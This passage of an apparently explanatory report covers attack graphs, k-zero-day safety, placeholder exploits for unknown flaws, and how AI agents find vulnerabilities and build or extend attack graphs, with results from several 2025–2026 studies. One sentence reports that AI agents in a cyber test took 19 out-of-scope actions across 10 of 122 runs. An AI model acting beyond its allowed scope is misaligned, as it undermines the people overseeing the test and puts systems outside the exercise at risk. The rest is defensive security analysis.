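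Preconditions are another source of error, and the evidence on how well models judge them is mixed. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that outside experts agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. Echo later examined 27 published vulnerabilities that the model had rated and found that 14 ratings didn't match, 13 of which were too high. Only one of eight "critical" ratings held. The two samples may differ in difficulty, and Echo compared the model's ratings with those from independent scorers and from maintainers, who know how people deploy their software.

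One of the overrated flaws was in Temporal, a program that coordinates tasks across servers. Mythos Preview rated the flaw critical, but the maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would first need a privileged internal credential. If an analyst added the flaw to an attack graph as the model described it, the edge would lack that precondition and the graph would overstate the attacker's reach. An agent that finds real edges can therefore also add false ones, especially when it assesses a program without information about the surrounding network.

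### Unfamiliar and live networks

*AgentCyberRange* measures how well agents perform without source code. One part has 15 real web applications with 110 known vulnerabilities, and the agent gets only each application's address. The other has eight simulated company networks with 156 hosts, where the agent gets an entry address and has to take over as many machines as possible. The best of the six systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the Codex coding tool, completed an average of 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks.

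Agents did better when the researchers gave them information that an outside attacker would have to find. GPT-5.5's score on the web tasks rose to 33.0% when it had details of the vulnerable pages and the types of flaw. Its score on the network tasks rose to 46.3% when it had a map of the network and its specific weaknesses. Much of the difficulty was in reaching the flaws. In the web applications, GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two actions from the starting page, but only 11% of those six actions away.

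One of the network tasks combined both kinds of work. The intended route was to break into a company's internal wiki, find login details there, use them to read another application's source code, and discover a new flaw in that code. None of the agents finished. After taking over the wiki, they did not search it systematically for login details, so they never reached the code. On such a route, an attacker who is good at finding flaws in supplied code can't use that skill until they have obtained the code.

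These scores may understate what the agents can do. The scoring program for web tasks compares each reported flaw with a list of known ones and gives no credit for a valid flaw that is missing from the list. The list works like a closed fact base, so the missing flaws are unmodelled edges in a fairly strict sense. Some of the unlisted flaws that the agents found were already public, and others were new. The researchers confirmed the new ones by hand. For example, GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular tool for generating images and other media, that lets an attacker write files outside the intended folder and might lead to control of the service.

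Agents can also use routes through objects outside the modelled network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 cyber test with open internet access in which agents took 19 out-of-scope actions across 10 of 122 runs.

The clearest human baseline comes from *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), in which ten professionals and several AI agents tested a university's computer science network of about 8,000 hosts. All of them had student-level accounts. The researchers asked the professionals to work for at least ten hours, and compared their work with the first ten hours of work by ARTEMIS, the researchers' own system, which coordinates many agents at once.

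The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, on a score that rewarded serious and technically difficult findings. It submitted 11 vulnerabilities, of which 9 were valid. Two of the professionals had 13 valid findings each, so it would have come third on a simple count of valid findings. Its main weaknesses were false reports and programs that required a graphical interface. Eight of the professionals submitted no false reports, while 18% of the better version's submissions and 45% of the other version's were invalid.

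How the researchers organised the agents mattered as much as the model. The weaker version of ARTEMIS, which used GPT-5, outscored half of the professionals, but GPT-5 in Codex outscored only two of them. Two other systems refused the task, and a third stalled while exploring the network. These were 2025 models, so the ranking is a poor guide to current ones.

Lin and colleagues' study shows that an agent can find usable weaknesses in a live network it has never seen before. It does not establish that nobody had modelled those weaknesses. The university already scanned its machines every month and set deadlines for repairs, so its staff may have known about some of the weaknesses. The researchers also watched the agents throughout and could stop them, and the university's IT staff knew about the test. If those staff had noticed a real intruder, they might have blocked the route before the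 intruder could use it.

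## Graphs with placeholders for unknown vulnerabilities

An analyst can enter flaw(2, login) into the fact base by hand to see what an attacker could do with an undiscovered flaw. Entering such a flaw for every service would be little help, because the attacker would then reach almost everything. Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2010) also give every service a hypothetical flaw, but they count how many different flaws an attacker needs to reach a target, a measure they call k-zero-day safety. Their later paper, the source of the three-host network, simplifies the definition and adds case studies.

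### What a placeholder requires and provides

A placeholder exploit is a hypothetical attack step that stands for a vulnerability nobody has found yet. Wang and colleagues create one for every remote service, meaning a service that other hosts can connect to. The step has three preconditions: the service runs on the target host, the source host has a connection to the target, and the attacker already has a privilege on the source host. Its postcondition is the privilege under which the service runs. In the notation of the three-host network, the rule is

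```
control(Y)  if  control(X) and link(X, Y, S) and runs(Y, S)
                and the attacker has an unknown flaw in S
```

The ordinary rule for control(Y) ends with the condition flaw(Y, S), which is false unless someone has listed that flaw. With a placeholder, the attacker can always take the step, but it adds to the count of unknown vulnerabilities used.

These conditions describe a bad case for the defender. A real flaw might also require an account on the target, or might only crash the service. Wang and colleagues choose the weakest requirements and the strongest result so that any error makes the count too low and understates the network's security. They give each service only one placeholder for the same reason, since one flaw is enough for the attacker.

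The model leaves out programs that run only locally, because an attacker who controls a host can install more of them. A second type of placeholder covers privilege escalation, in which an attacker who has taken over a service gains higher privileges on the same host. Another placeholder, for the network firewall, lets the attacker reopen the blocked connection to host 2.

Known vulnerabilities remain ordinary edges and add nothing to the count. Trust relationships and misconfigurations can enter the graph in the same way, as shortcuts that let the attacker succeed with one fewer unknown flaw. The graph represents insider attacks and user mistakes as conditions that hold from the start. For example, if an insider already controls host 1, one flaw in the login service is enough to take over host 2.

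An analyst cannot simply add placeholders to a finished attack graph, because the tool that built it may have discarded known exploits that the attacker could not reach, and a placeholder might make them reachable.

### Counting distinct flaws

Hosts 1 and 2 run the same login service, so an attacker who finds a flaw in it can use it on both. Wang and colleagues therefore count two placeholder exploits as one when both use the same vulnerability. They also do so when one exploit takes over a service and the other raises the attacker's privilege on that host, if no isolation (such as a virtual machine) separates the service from the higher privilege.

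For an attack sequence q, let d(q) be the size of the largest set of placeholder exploits in q that contains no related pair. If seq(a) is the set of all attack sequences that reach target a, then

k(a) = min { d(q) : q ∈ seq(a) }.

k is a minimum because the attacker needs only one route. An ordinary attack graph shows only whether k is zero, meaning that known vulnerabilities are enough to reach the target, or greater than zero. Strictly, a target with k = 2 is "1-zero-day safe", since it withstands any single unknown flaw, but Wang and colleagues also call it 2-zero-day safe.

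For a network with several targets, they average k across the targets, weighting each by its value. This average can hide a weak point. If two equally valuable targets have k = 1 and k = 3, the average is 2, although a single flaw is enough to reach the first.

### The three-host network under two login policies

The paper's example is the three-host network without the known flaw in host 1's web server. An ordinary attack graph of this network shows no route to host 2, whatever the rules for logging in to host 1. The simplest rules let anyone connect to host 1's login service. Stricter rules use a firewall program on host 1 to accept logins only from certain addresses, which exclude host 0's. That program may also have a flaw, so it has its own placeholder.

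| Route to host 2 | Flaws needed if login to host 1 is open | Flaws needed if login to host 1 is restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Web server on host 1, then login service on host 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Login service on host 1, then login service on host 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Network firewall, then login service on host 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Smallest count (k) | 1 | 2 |

With open login, one flaw in the login service gives the attacker access to both hosts. With restricted login, the attacker must first get past the firewall program on host 1, which takes another flaw. The restriction therefore doubles k from one to two, although it looks pointless in an ordinary attack graph.

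With the known flaw back in the web server, the attacker takes over host 1 without any unknown flaw and needs only one, in the login service, to take over host 2. So k = 1 under both policies. Neither restricting logins nor repairing the web server raises k on its own, but doing both raises it to 2.

### Computing the count

Finding k is NP-hard in general. Wang and colleagues prove this by showing that a fast method for finding k would also quickly find the attack with the fewest steps in an ordinary attack graph, a problem already known to be NP-hard. Their exact method lists every combination of exploits that reaches the target, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially.

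Checking whether k reaches a fixed threshold takes polynomial time. In a network with 50 services, each with its own possible flaw, an analyst can test whether any two flaws are enough to reach the target by running the derivation loop once for each of the 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. The number of sets to check grows with the square of the number of services for pairs and with the cube for triples. It grows exponentially only when the size of the sets has no limit. Wang and colleagues use a forward search that stops once a route has used too many flaws. They also give a polynomial method for networks in which most combined requirements and repeated flaws stay within one host or a small group of hosts.

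All of these methods assume attack monotonicity, which can make k too low but never too high.

Even a polynomial method is impractical if the full graph is too large to build. Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues, in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2013), build only the parts they need, in up to three stages:

1. Check whether k is at least some minimum the owner will accept. If it is not, the owner should strengthen the network before going further.
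2. Estimate an upper bound on k by following the most promising partial routes and dropping the rest.
3. If the upper bound is small enough, compute k exactly, reusing the parts of the graph already built.

With a minimum of three, the check took about 20 seconds on an 80,000-node graph, and the program usually generated less than half of the graph. The estimate in the second stage was about 1.4 times the true k at the fastest setting, which keeps only one partial route at each step. The accuracy test used graphs of at most 341 nodes because it required calculating the true k by brute force.

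An upper bound on k can make a network look safer than it is. Albanese and colleagues show this on the three-host network with open login, where the search returns 2 if it starts with the network firewall, although the true value is 1. A defender who needs assurance should rely on the minimum from the first stage and use the estimate only to judge whether an exact calculation is feasible.

### Changes that lower k

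Even a sensible precaution can lower k. In one of Wang and colleagues' case studies, a company wants to protect a file server. Two other machines, hosts 1 and 5, run web servers with a known flaw. An attacker must exploit two unknown flaws to take over the file server, for example one in the company's mail service and one in the file-sharing service.

The company adds a backup server, so an attacker must now control both servers to destroy every copy. The effect depends on where the backup goes:

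| Position of the backup server | k |
|---|---|
| No backup | 2 |
| Beside the file server | 2 |
| On the part of the network behind host 5 | 1 |
| Behind an additional file-transfer server | 3 |

Placing the backup server beside the file server adds nothing to k, because both machines run the same file-sharing service and the same flaw opens both. Placing it behind host 5 makes the attack easier. The attacker uses the known web flaw to take over host 1 and then host 5, and needs one unknown flaw to enter the backup server. The attacker can then use that same flaw on the file server, because the company had changed its firewall rules to let the backup server connect to it.

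In another case study, the target is behind two firewalls, and an attacker needs four unknown flaws to reach it. If an administrator's computer runs an unnecessary remote-command service with a known flaw, the attacker can avoid one firewall and k falls to three. An ordinary attack graph shows no route to the target in either case, so it gives no reason to remove the service. Patching a known flaw in a different machine on the same network leaves k unchanged.

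### Limits of the measure

Wang and colleagues name several limits of the measure. It treats all unknown flaws as equally likely, although some operating systems have better security records than others. It can handle uncertainty only by assuming the worst, so an analyst who assumes a possible insider on every host will conclude that no network can withstand even one unknown flaw. Nobody had tested the measure against real attacks. Such a test would require both attack records and detailed descriptions of the networks involved.

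The remaining limit is that the placeholder's preconditions are fixed. They exclude attacks that need no network connection, such as malicious code set to run at a certain time. Janse van Rensburg's thesis, which sorts 26 real vulnerabilities in smart-home devices by what an attacker needs, suggests how much else they exclude. Eleven require only access to the home network, which fits the placeholder well. Eight require the attacker to touch the device or be close to it, for example to send it false wireless signals. Company networks probably have a smaller share of such flaws than homes with connected locks and doorbells, but a placeholder for remote services would miss them in either setting.

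### Graphs built from connections alone

Janse van Rensburg's topology-inferred graphs use no vulnerability data. They require only a list of hosts and which of them can communicate, and every connection to a device counts as a possible exploit. An attacker who controls a host gains access to its networks, and with access to a network may be able to take over any host on it. Other edges represent privilege escalation within a host. A step, such as sending traffic from a host the attacker already controls, is labeled "trivial" if it needs no additional weakness.

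The result should contain every edge of a graph built from vulnerability data for the same hosts and connections. It is quick to build and update, and it works for new devices that nobody has studied. But it has many more edges, and a path through it shows only that machines can communicate, which is much weaker evidence than a path of known exploits. According to the thesis, standard analysis methods would severely underestimate a network's security if they treated every edge in this graph as a real exploit.

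On the three-host network, the graph leads from host 0 to host 1 and then to host 2. The basic version counts two hosts as connected if they can exchange any kind of traffic. Host 0 can always reach host 1's web server, so neither restricting logins to host 1 nor repairing the web server changes the graph. Wang and colleagues' model needs more detail about services, but it can show that the two measures together make the attack harder.

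The thesis suggests adding known exploits as a separate set of edges, which would restore some of this information but again require vulnerability data. The thesis also notes that exploits on a network are not independent, since an attacker who can use a vulnerability once can presumably use it again. Counting the difficult steps along a path would therefore overstate the attacker's work whenever the same flaw gives access to several hosts.

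### How much protection a second flaw adds

The argument for preferring a larger k is that an attacker is less likely to have several unknown flaws than one. Wang and colleagues note that the likelihood falls exponentially if the flaws are independent, although they do not commit to any statistical model. If an attacker has a usable flaw in any given service with probability p, and the flaws are independent, then a route that needs k flaws is open with probability

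p × p × … × p = pᵏ.

The values of p below are illustrative. For p = 0.05, requiring a second flaw cuts the probability from 0.05 to 0.0025, a factor of 20. For p = 0.5, it cuts the probability from 0.5 to 0.25, a factor of 2. In general, each extra flaw required cuts the risk on a route by a factor of 1/p, so it protects less as flaws become easier to obtain.

A network usually has more than one route, and k ignores how many there are. In the three-host network without known flaws, every route to host 2 needs a flaw in the login service. With open login, that flaw is enough, so the attacker succeeds with probability p. With restricted login, the attacker also needs a flaw in at least one of three other programs: the web server, the firewall program on host 1 or the network firewall. The probability is then

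p × (1 − (1 − p)³).

| Case | k | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-host network, open login | 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Three-host network, restricted login | 2 | 0.007 | 0.44 |
| A network with three separate routes, each needing two different flaws | 2 | 0.007 | 0.58 |

Restricting logins makes a successful attack about seven times less likely when flaws are rare. When the attacker has a flaw in half of all services, it lowers the probability only from 0.50 to 0.44, although k still doubles.

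The last row shows that ranking networks by k can put them in the wrong order. At p = 0.5, a network with three separate two-flaw routes is easier to break into than one with a single one-flaw route. At p = 0.05, the first network would need 21 separate two-flaw routes to be the easier one. Counting the flaws on the easiest route is therefore a reasonable way to rank networks only while unknown flaws are rare.

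In *Network Diversity*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues also argue that focusing on the easiest route gives only a partial picture, and they add a measure that combines all routes. Their calculations assume that an attacker can exploit a given type of service with probability 0.08 and, if so, can exploit each instance of it with probability 0.9. The 0.08 comes from a standard severity scale and is not an observed frequency.

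| What the attacker needs | Two services of the same type | Two services of different types |
|---|---|---|
| Both services | 0.0648 | 0.0064 |
| Either service | 0.0792 | 0.1536 |

If the attacker needs both services, using the same software for both makes success about ten times as likely. If either service is enough, using different software nearly doubles the attacker's chance, because the attacker can search two programs for flaws instead of one. The count k reflects the benefit of different software along one route, but not the added risk of giving the attacker alternatives.

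### Scarcity and independence when AI finds the flaws

Even before AI could find unknown flaws, attackers sometimes had several. Stuxnet, a worm that attacked industrial control systems, used four, and Wang and colleagues cite it as a reason to plan for more than one. They also wrote in 2010 that defenders should require a larger k when more zero-day vulnerabilities are available.

Flaws have since become much easier to find, as the results from Mythos Preview and other AI systems show. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, shows this change over time most clearly. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer, who says the project's security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and now receives five to ten a day, most of them correct. TechSpot (2026) reports that catalogued vulnerabilities fixed in each kernel release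 have risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (2026) quotes Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, who says he had never found a remotely exploitable memory error of this kind in the kernel before using AI and now has several.

These figures measure discovery, which is only one factor in p. A flaw helps an attacker only until the defender repairs it, and the kernel's maintainers fixed the vulnerabilities TechSpot counted. If defenders search first and repair quickly, cheap discovery could eventually lower p for well-maintained software. For now, repairs are far behind discovery, as the small share of patched flaws in Anthropic's programme shows, and organisations then take time to install the patches. Many of the flaws also give an attacker less than the full control a placeholder assumes. The evidence supports a higher p during this backlog,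 particularly for neglected software, but does not establish its value.

Easier discovery also affects independence. The same kernel maintainers now receive duplicate reports every day, which Tarreau says never happened before. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), who also maintains the kernel, wrote in April that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs*, the project's rules for reporting flaws, requires anyone who finds a flaw with AI to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such flaws at once, often on the same day. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, calls flaws found with AI "pretty much by definition not secret" in a message quoted by Tom's Hardware.

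Duplicate reports show that different people with similar tools find the same flaws. An attacker is then more likely to have a flaw that somebody else has also found, and a defender who runs the same tools is more likely to find it in time. But the kernel reports do not measure whether an attacker who has a flaw in one service is more likely to have a flaw in another, which is the kind of independence that matters to the argument for k.

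There is still good reason to expect such a link, because an attacker with a capable agent can use it on every service on a route. Suppose one attacker in ten has an agent that finds a usable flaw in any given service with probability 0.5, and the other nine never find any. Averaged over all attackers, p is 0.05, and the independent formula gives 0.0025 for a route that needs two flaws. The true average is 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025, ten times as high. For an attacker who has the agent, the probability is 0.25. These numbers are again illustrative, but whenever attackers differ in skill, multiplying average probabilities understates the risk from routes that need several flaws.

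### Which missing edges placeholders cover

Placeholders are designed for one of the five kinds of missing edge, an unknown vulnerability in a listed service. When another kind of edge is missing, the graph may still show a route to the target, but it can overstate how many unknown flaws the attacker needs. Every row of the table starts from the three-host network with the web server repaired and logins to host 1 restricted, so the model always gives k = 2 for host 2.

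| What the model lacks | Unknown flaws really needed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A fact: the firewall has a forgotten opening from host 0 to host 2's login service | 1 | The attacker needs only a flaw in the login service |
| An unknown vulnerability: host 2's login service has a flaw nobody has found | 2 | The placeholder already stands for this flaw |
| A rule: a password stored on host 1 works on host 2 | 1 | After taking over host 1, the attacker can log in |
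| A correct precondition: a known flaw on host 2 does not require an account | 1 | After taking over host 1, the attacker can use the known flaw |
| An object: host 2 installs updates from a supplier whose server has a known flaw | 0 | The attacker can send a malicious update |

Omissions can only make k too high, just as they can only make the shortest path seem too long. The worst-case assumptions about each placeholder push k down, and the two errors may not cancel.

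The same problem arises when a scanner misses a known vulnerability, as happened in Sommestad and Sandström's test. Placeholders could have added edges for the break-ins that MulVAL failed to predict, but each placeholder would have counted as an unknown flaw, even though the flaws were public.

To correct the last row, an analyst would have to list the supplier's server and also add a rule for malicious updates. The placeholder's preconditions do not describe this attack, because host 2 fetches the updates and the attack does not go through a remote service on host 2. In a topology-inferred graph, any communication between hosts counts as a possible attack step, so listing the server and its connection to host 2 would be enough to add the edge.

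## Graphs extended by language models and during an attack

A placeholder represents an unknown flaw without describing it, but a language model can propose the missing fact or rule. Before an attack, the model can read scanner reports, documentation or accounts of past attacks and write new entries for the fact base and rule base. During an attack, an agent can record what it observes as new nodes and edges.

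Suppose the three-host model lacks the rule for logging in with a stored password. If a language model writes that rule in advance, the attack-graph tool derives the route to host 2 as soon as a scan finds a saved password on host 1. Alternatively, an agent that controls host 1 can find the password, try it on host 2 and add the edge if the login works. A rule written in advance may be wrong for this network, but a defender can act on it before anyone breaks in. The agent's edge is more reliable because it has been tested, but it enters the graph only after an attacker or the defender's test agent has found it.

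### Rules written before the attack

Stevanovic and Wachter (2026), in *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting. Towards Neuro-Symbolic Vulnerability Hunting*, combine language models with MulVAL. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o first turned descriptions of attacks into Datalog rules, but the models take no part in computing a graph. Trivy scans the target for known vulnerabilities and unsafe settings, Semgrep searches source code for insecure patterns, and Nmap finds open network services. A program translates the three scanners' reports into facts, and MulVAL derives the paths as usual.

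The rules have two layers. The upper layer covers the techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which are too abstract to match a scanner's output directly. The lower layer describes common web vulnerabilities. Connecting rules combine an exposed page, a type of weakness and the attacker's ability to reach it into a condition that an ATT&CK rule can use.

Stevanovic and Wachter also limited the vocabulary by reviewing an initial list of predicates (names for properties and relations, such as "control" and "link" in the three-host network) and requiring the models to reuse these unless a new one was strictly necessary. Reusing predicates makes the rules more likely to connect. The researchers inspected the web rules by hand, but the system does not automatically check whether a rule is correct.

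Other systems take their rules from reports of real attacks. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes Aurora, which translates such reports into a planning language, and MM-AttackKG, which combines a report's text with its flowcharts. Taking rules from reports could shorten delays like the one before BloodHound covered the certificate attacks, but only for techniques already reported.

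### Results on 54 web tasks

Stevanovic and Wachter tested their system on 54 web exercises from CyBench, a collection of deliberately vulnerable applications in which the solver must obtain a hidden piece of text. For each exercise, they read the source code and published solution, then noted which classes of vulnerability the solution requires.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one path to a goal | 54 |
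| Tasks whose paths included every required class | 28 |
| Tasks whose paths included one of two required classes | 2 |
| Tasks whose paths included no required class | 24 |
| Mean coverage of the required classes | 53.7% |
| Mean share of paths that matched no required class | 83.9% |

The mean coverage follows from the three rows above it: (28 + 2 × 0.5) / 54 = 53.7%.

All 54 graphs reached a goal, including the 24 that contained none of the vulnerabilities needed to solve the task. A goal counts as reached if the rules produce at least one path to it, whether or not that path would work. As long as no rule uses negation, adding a false rule can raise the number of goals reached but never lower it. A rule that treated every reachable web service as compromised would give a perfect score on any set of tasks that each have a reachable web service. Measuring completeness requires identifying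 the real attack steps the graph lacks, which takes some knowledge of the target from outside the graph.

Coverage uses such knowledge but is a lenient measure. A class counts as covered if it appears in at least one path, even if the graph puts the weakness on the wrong page or gives it the wrong preconditions.

The 83.9% figure combines two situations. In the 24 tasks with no coverage, every path is irrelevant by definition. The mean for the other 30 tasks must therefore be

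(54 × 83.9% − 24 × 100%) / 30 ≈ 71%.

Even when a graph included a required vulnerability class, most of its paths had nothing to do with the known solution.

Some of these paths may still work. The researchers' notes record only the vulnerabilities used in the known solution, and an application can have a second way in that its designer never intended. The list of known flaws in *AgentCyberRange* had the same limitation. Stevanovic and Wachter warn that limiting the rules to known solutions could stop an agent from trying alternatives that would succeed. Nobody tried the irrelevant paths in the 54 tasks, so it is unknown how many would work, and 83.9% is therefore not an error rate.

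The graphs most often missed cross-site scripting (planting code that runs in another user's browser), which was absent in six tasks whose solutions needed it. They missed ways around a login in four tasks and access to files outside the permitted folder in three. A scanner may have failed to detect the weakness, the translation program may have dropped it, or the rules may not have covered it. The study did not measure how often each happened, so it is unclear whether better scanners or more rules would help more.

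The system took a median of 24.9 seconds per task, fast enough to run repeatedly during an attack. Stevanovic and Wachter have not yet tested whether the graphs help an agent.

### Rebuilding known graphs from partial information

A more direct test of what a model has learned about attack steps is to hide a known graph and ask the model to rebuild it. In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) did this with seven graphs of 6 to 30 nodes, based on documented types of attack such as ransomware and the compromise of a software supplier. Four models (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) each rebuilt every graph four times, with a different amount of information each time. The same four models then scored all 112 results from 0 to 10.

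| Information given | Structure | Meaning of the nodes | Realism of the attack | Overall match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario name, full description, defences and their costs | 7.42 | 7.38 | 9.11 | 7.57 |
| The same without the costs | 7.21 | 7.42 | 8.98 | 7.53 |
| Scenario name and names of the defences | 7.16 | 6.99 | 9.03 | 7.26 |
| Names of the defences only | 6.46 | 5.72 | 8.54 | 6.03 |

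Given only the names of the defences, the models still produced attacks that scored 8.54 for realism, but the score for the meaning of the nodes fell to 5.72. The attacks were believable but differed from the one in the hidden graph. An analyst who judges a generated graph by whether it looks plausible could easily accept such errors.

Every prompt also gave the exact number of nodes and edges. Let T be the set of edges in the true graph and M the set in the rebuilt one. If a model follows the instruction, the two sets have the same size, so

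|M \ T| = |M| − |M ∩ T| = |T| − |M ∩ T| = |T \ M|.

The left side is the number of false edges, and the right side is the number of missed ones. The hint makes them equal, so we cannot tell from the test whether a model working without it would add too many edges or too few. In one case, the supply-chain graph, the hint also reveals much of the graph's shape, because a connected graph with 14 nodes and 13 edges can have only one route from start to target.

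The scores are uncertain because they are models' opinions, not counts of matching edges. In another experiment, Malacaria and Zhang had the same four models rate a deliberately poor set of defences on a scale from 1 to 6. The set averaged 1.76 under a neutral name and 3.44 when labelled "optimal". The judges of the rebuilt graphs saw no such label, but the result is a reason for caution about their scores.

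The experiment is good evidence that models can describe how familiar attacks usually proceed. It is much weaker evidence that they can identify which steps are possible in a particular network, because the prompts gave general scenarios and the attacks followed well-documented patterns.

### Graphs built from an agent's observations

An agent attacking a network has information specific to that network. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, present G-CTR, a system in which a language model turns the log of an agent's commands and results into an attack graph. For five real security exercises, they compared the graphs built by five models with those built by human experts. The models took under a minute per exercise, while the experts took 30 to 90 minutes. The models identified 70–90% of the key nodes that the experts found.

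That figure describes nodes, and two graphs can have the same nodes but different edges. In the three-host network, one graph might lead from host 0 to host 1 and then to host 2, while another leads from host 0 directly to hosts 1 and 2. Only the first graph shows that protecting host 1 would protect host 2.

Individual models also recorded too little or too much. In one exercise, GPT-4o recorded that an interface was vulnerable but did not identify the flaw. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 marked four nodes as vulnerable where the expert had marked two, and some of the extra nodes were only parts of the agent's written report.

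The experts' graphs are also an incomplete standard, since they describe only the exercise, not everything possible on the target. If the agent never tried a certain attack, both the expert's graph and the model's could omit it, and the comparison would not count the omission as an error. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that their game-theoretic layer "does not invent new attacks" but reorganises the agent's own actions. They also limit each graph to between 4 and 25 nodes, partly to prevent invented nodes, although such a limit can also exclude real ones.

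During an attack, G-CTR updates the graph after about every 80 tool calls, calculates the best strategies for attacker and defender, and gives the agent a summary. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested this on an exercise built around Shellshock, a vulnerability catalogued in 2014. The agent succeeded in 2 of 15 runs without summaries, 3 of 15 with summaries from a fixed template, and 6 of 14 with summaries written by a model. The last result is promising, but if model-written summaries made no difference, a gap at least this large between runs with and without them would still appear by chance about 11% of the time. Because the vulnerability was already public, any improvement came from using known steps better rather than from finding a new kind of step.

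*Thinking in Graphs* (Dos Santos, 2026) proposes using a graph as an agent's long-term memory. Its design, ChainGraph, connects an ordinary coding agent to a graph database. After each tool run, the agent can add a finding, the attack steps it makes possible, and the credentials those steps require or produce. A separate script saves the tool's output and calculates a digital fingerprint of it, so that a reviewer can check the evidence for each finding. The agent can then query the database for the shortest path to its goal instead of rereading its whole history.

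Dos Santos demonstrated ChainGraph with a single run on a made-up company network. The graph had 48 nodes and 50 edges, and the database returned an eight-node path from a medium-severity weakness to full control. By a rough estimate, the answer took 54 tokens, compared with 3,500 for rereading the data.

In the demonstration, the database searched for and found a path that was in the data from the start. No agent explored a network or built the graph, so the demonstration does not test discovery. It also provides no evidence for Dos Santos's conclusion that AI agents can already chain attacks from start to finish and only lacked a graph to do it with. The most important measurements here are how often an edge that a model adds is real and how many real edges the model misses, and the paper leaves both to future work.

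The search can also return paths that do not work. A MulVAL derivation requires all of a step's preconditions to hold at the same time. A shortest-path query requires only a chain of connections, so it can pass through a step that also requires a credential the attacker does not have.

### Entailment checks

A language model can propose steps that do not exist, so some systems check its proposals against established knowledge before accepting them. EntaiLLM, a 2026 system by Kaustuv Mukherji and colleagues for analysing compiled programs, treats a path proposed by a model as a hypothesis. As Stevanovic and Wachter describe it, the system allows an agent to carry out the path only if the path follows logically from existing knowledge about the domain.

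*Veritas* (2026) filters possible paths through a compiled program before passing them to a language model. It extracts facts from the program, such as which functions call one another and how they pass data. It then follows each path from function to function and rejects it if the facts show no way for the data to get through one of the steps.

A less strict method is to ask another model. In *ACaM* (2026), which looks for weaknesses in the code of AI agents, a separate model call judges whether each candidate path is real. The judge can accept a path that no written rule covers, but it may make the same mistake as the model that proposed the path. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that correctly reported a memory error but placed it in the wrong part of the program. A second model, asked to check the explanation, missed the mistake because an outdated comment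 in the code misled it. Errors of this kind can give a real edge in an attack graph the wrong preconditions.

An entailment check avoids this because it applies fixed rules. Its limit follows from the derivation loop. Let K be the existing facts and rules, and D(K) everything that the loop derives from them. The check accepts a proposed conclusion c only if c is in D(K). Adding c to the knowledge then changes nothing:

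if c ∈ D(K), then D(K ∪ {c}) = D(K).

Every accepted step was therefore already in the graph, at least implicitly. The model may have saved a long search for these steps, but it did not extend the graph.

An unmodelled edge is a real step that the tool cannot derive, so a strict entailment check rejects all such edges. Three proposals for the three-host network illustrate this. The fact base lists the flaw in host 1's web server, but the model has no rule for stored passwords.

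| Proposed step | Works in the real network? | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Take over host 1 through the listed flaw in its web server | Yes | Accepted |
| Log in to host 2 with a password stored on host 1 | Yes | Rejected, because no rule covers it |
| Take over host 2 through a login flaw that the language model made up | No | Rejected, because no fact supports it |

The check cannot distinguish the second proposal from the third because the facts and rules of the three-host network describe only what is true or possible. They can support a proposal but cannot contradict it. Rejecting unsupported proposals applies the closed-world assumption again, this time to the model's suggestions. Under an open-world reading, both proposals would stay in the graph as possibilities until someone tested them.

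Entailment checks are still useful when a wrong step would do harm. Industrial plants, for example, often limit active testing because a failed attempt can interrupt a physical process. Stevanovic and Wachter suggest using attack graphs to restrict what a testing agent may do, which could reduce disruptive actions. Such an agent may be safe to run, but if it finds no route, the defender learns only that no route follows from the existing knowledge.

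The check also depends on that knowledge being correct. If a scanner wrongly reports a flaw, the check accepts every false step that follows from it.

### The trade-off between missed and false edges

If T is the set of real edges and M is the set of edges in the graph, the missed edges are T \ M and the false edges are M \ T. A stricter rule for accepting proposed edges tends to reduce the false edges and increase the missed ones.

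Suppose, for illustration, that a network has 40 real edges and the existing facts and rules yield 25 of them, with no false ones. A language model proposes 60 more edges, of which 10 are real. An agent tests the proposals and carries out 6 of the 10 real ones.

| Rule for accepting proposals | Real edges in the graph | Missed edges | False edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that existing knowledge entails | 25 | 15 | 0 |
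| All of them | 35 | 5 | 50 |
| Only those that an agent has carried out | 31 | 9 | 0 |

Whether to accept doubtful edges depends on what the defender wants to know. A finding that the target is safe may be wrong if the graph is missing edges, and a finding that an attacker can reach it may be wrong if some edges are false. A false edge may lead to an unnecessary check or repair, whereas a missed one can leave a route open. Defenders therefore have reason to accept doubtful edges, until so many machines look vulnerable that the graph no longer helps to set priorities.

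A longer path is more likely to contain a false edge, and a single false edge makes the whole path fail. If each edge a language model proposes has a 90% chance of being real, independently of the others, a path of five such edges is real with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. For ten edges the probability falls to 0.35, so most paths of that length would be false even though most of the edges are real.

Testing does better than the entailment check in the example because it adds new information from the network. But a test can crash a service or lock an account, and a failed attempt does not prove that a step is impossible.

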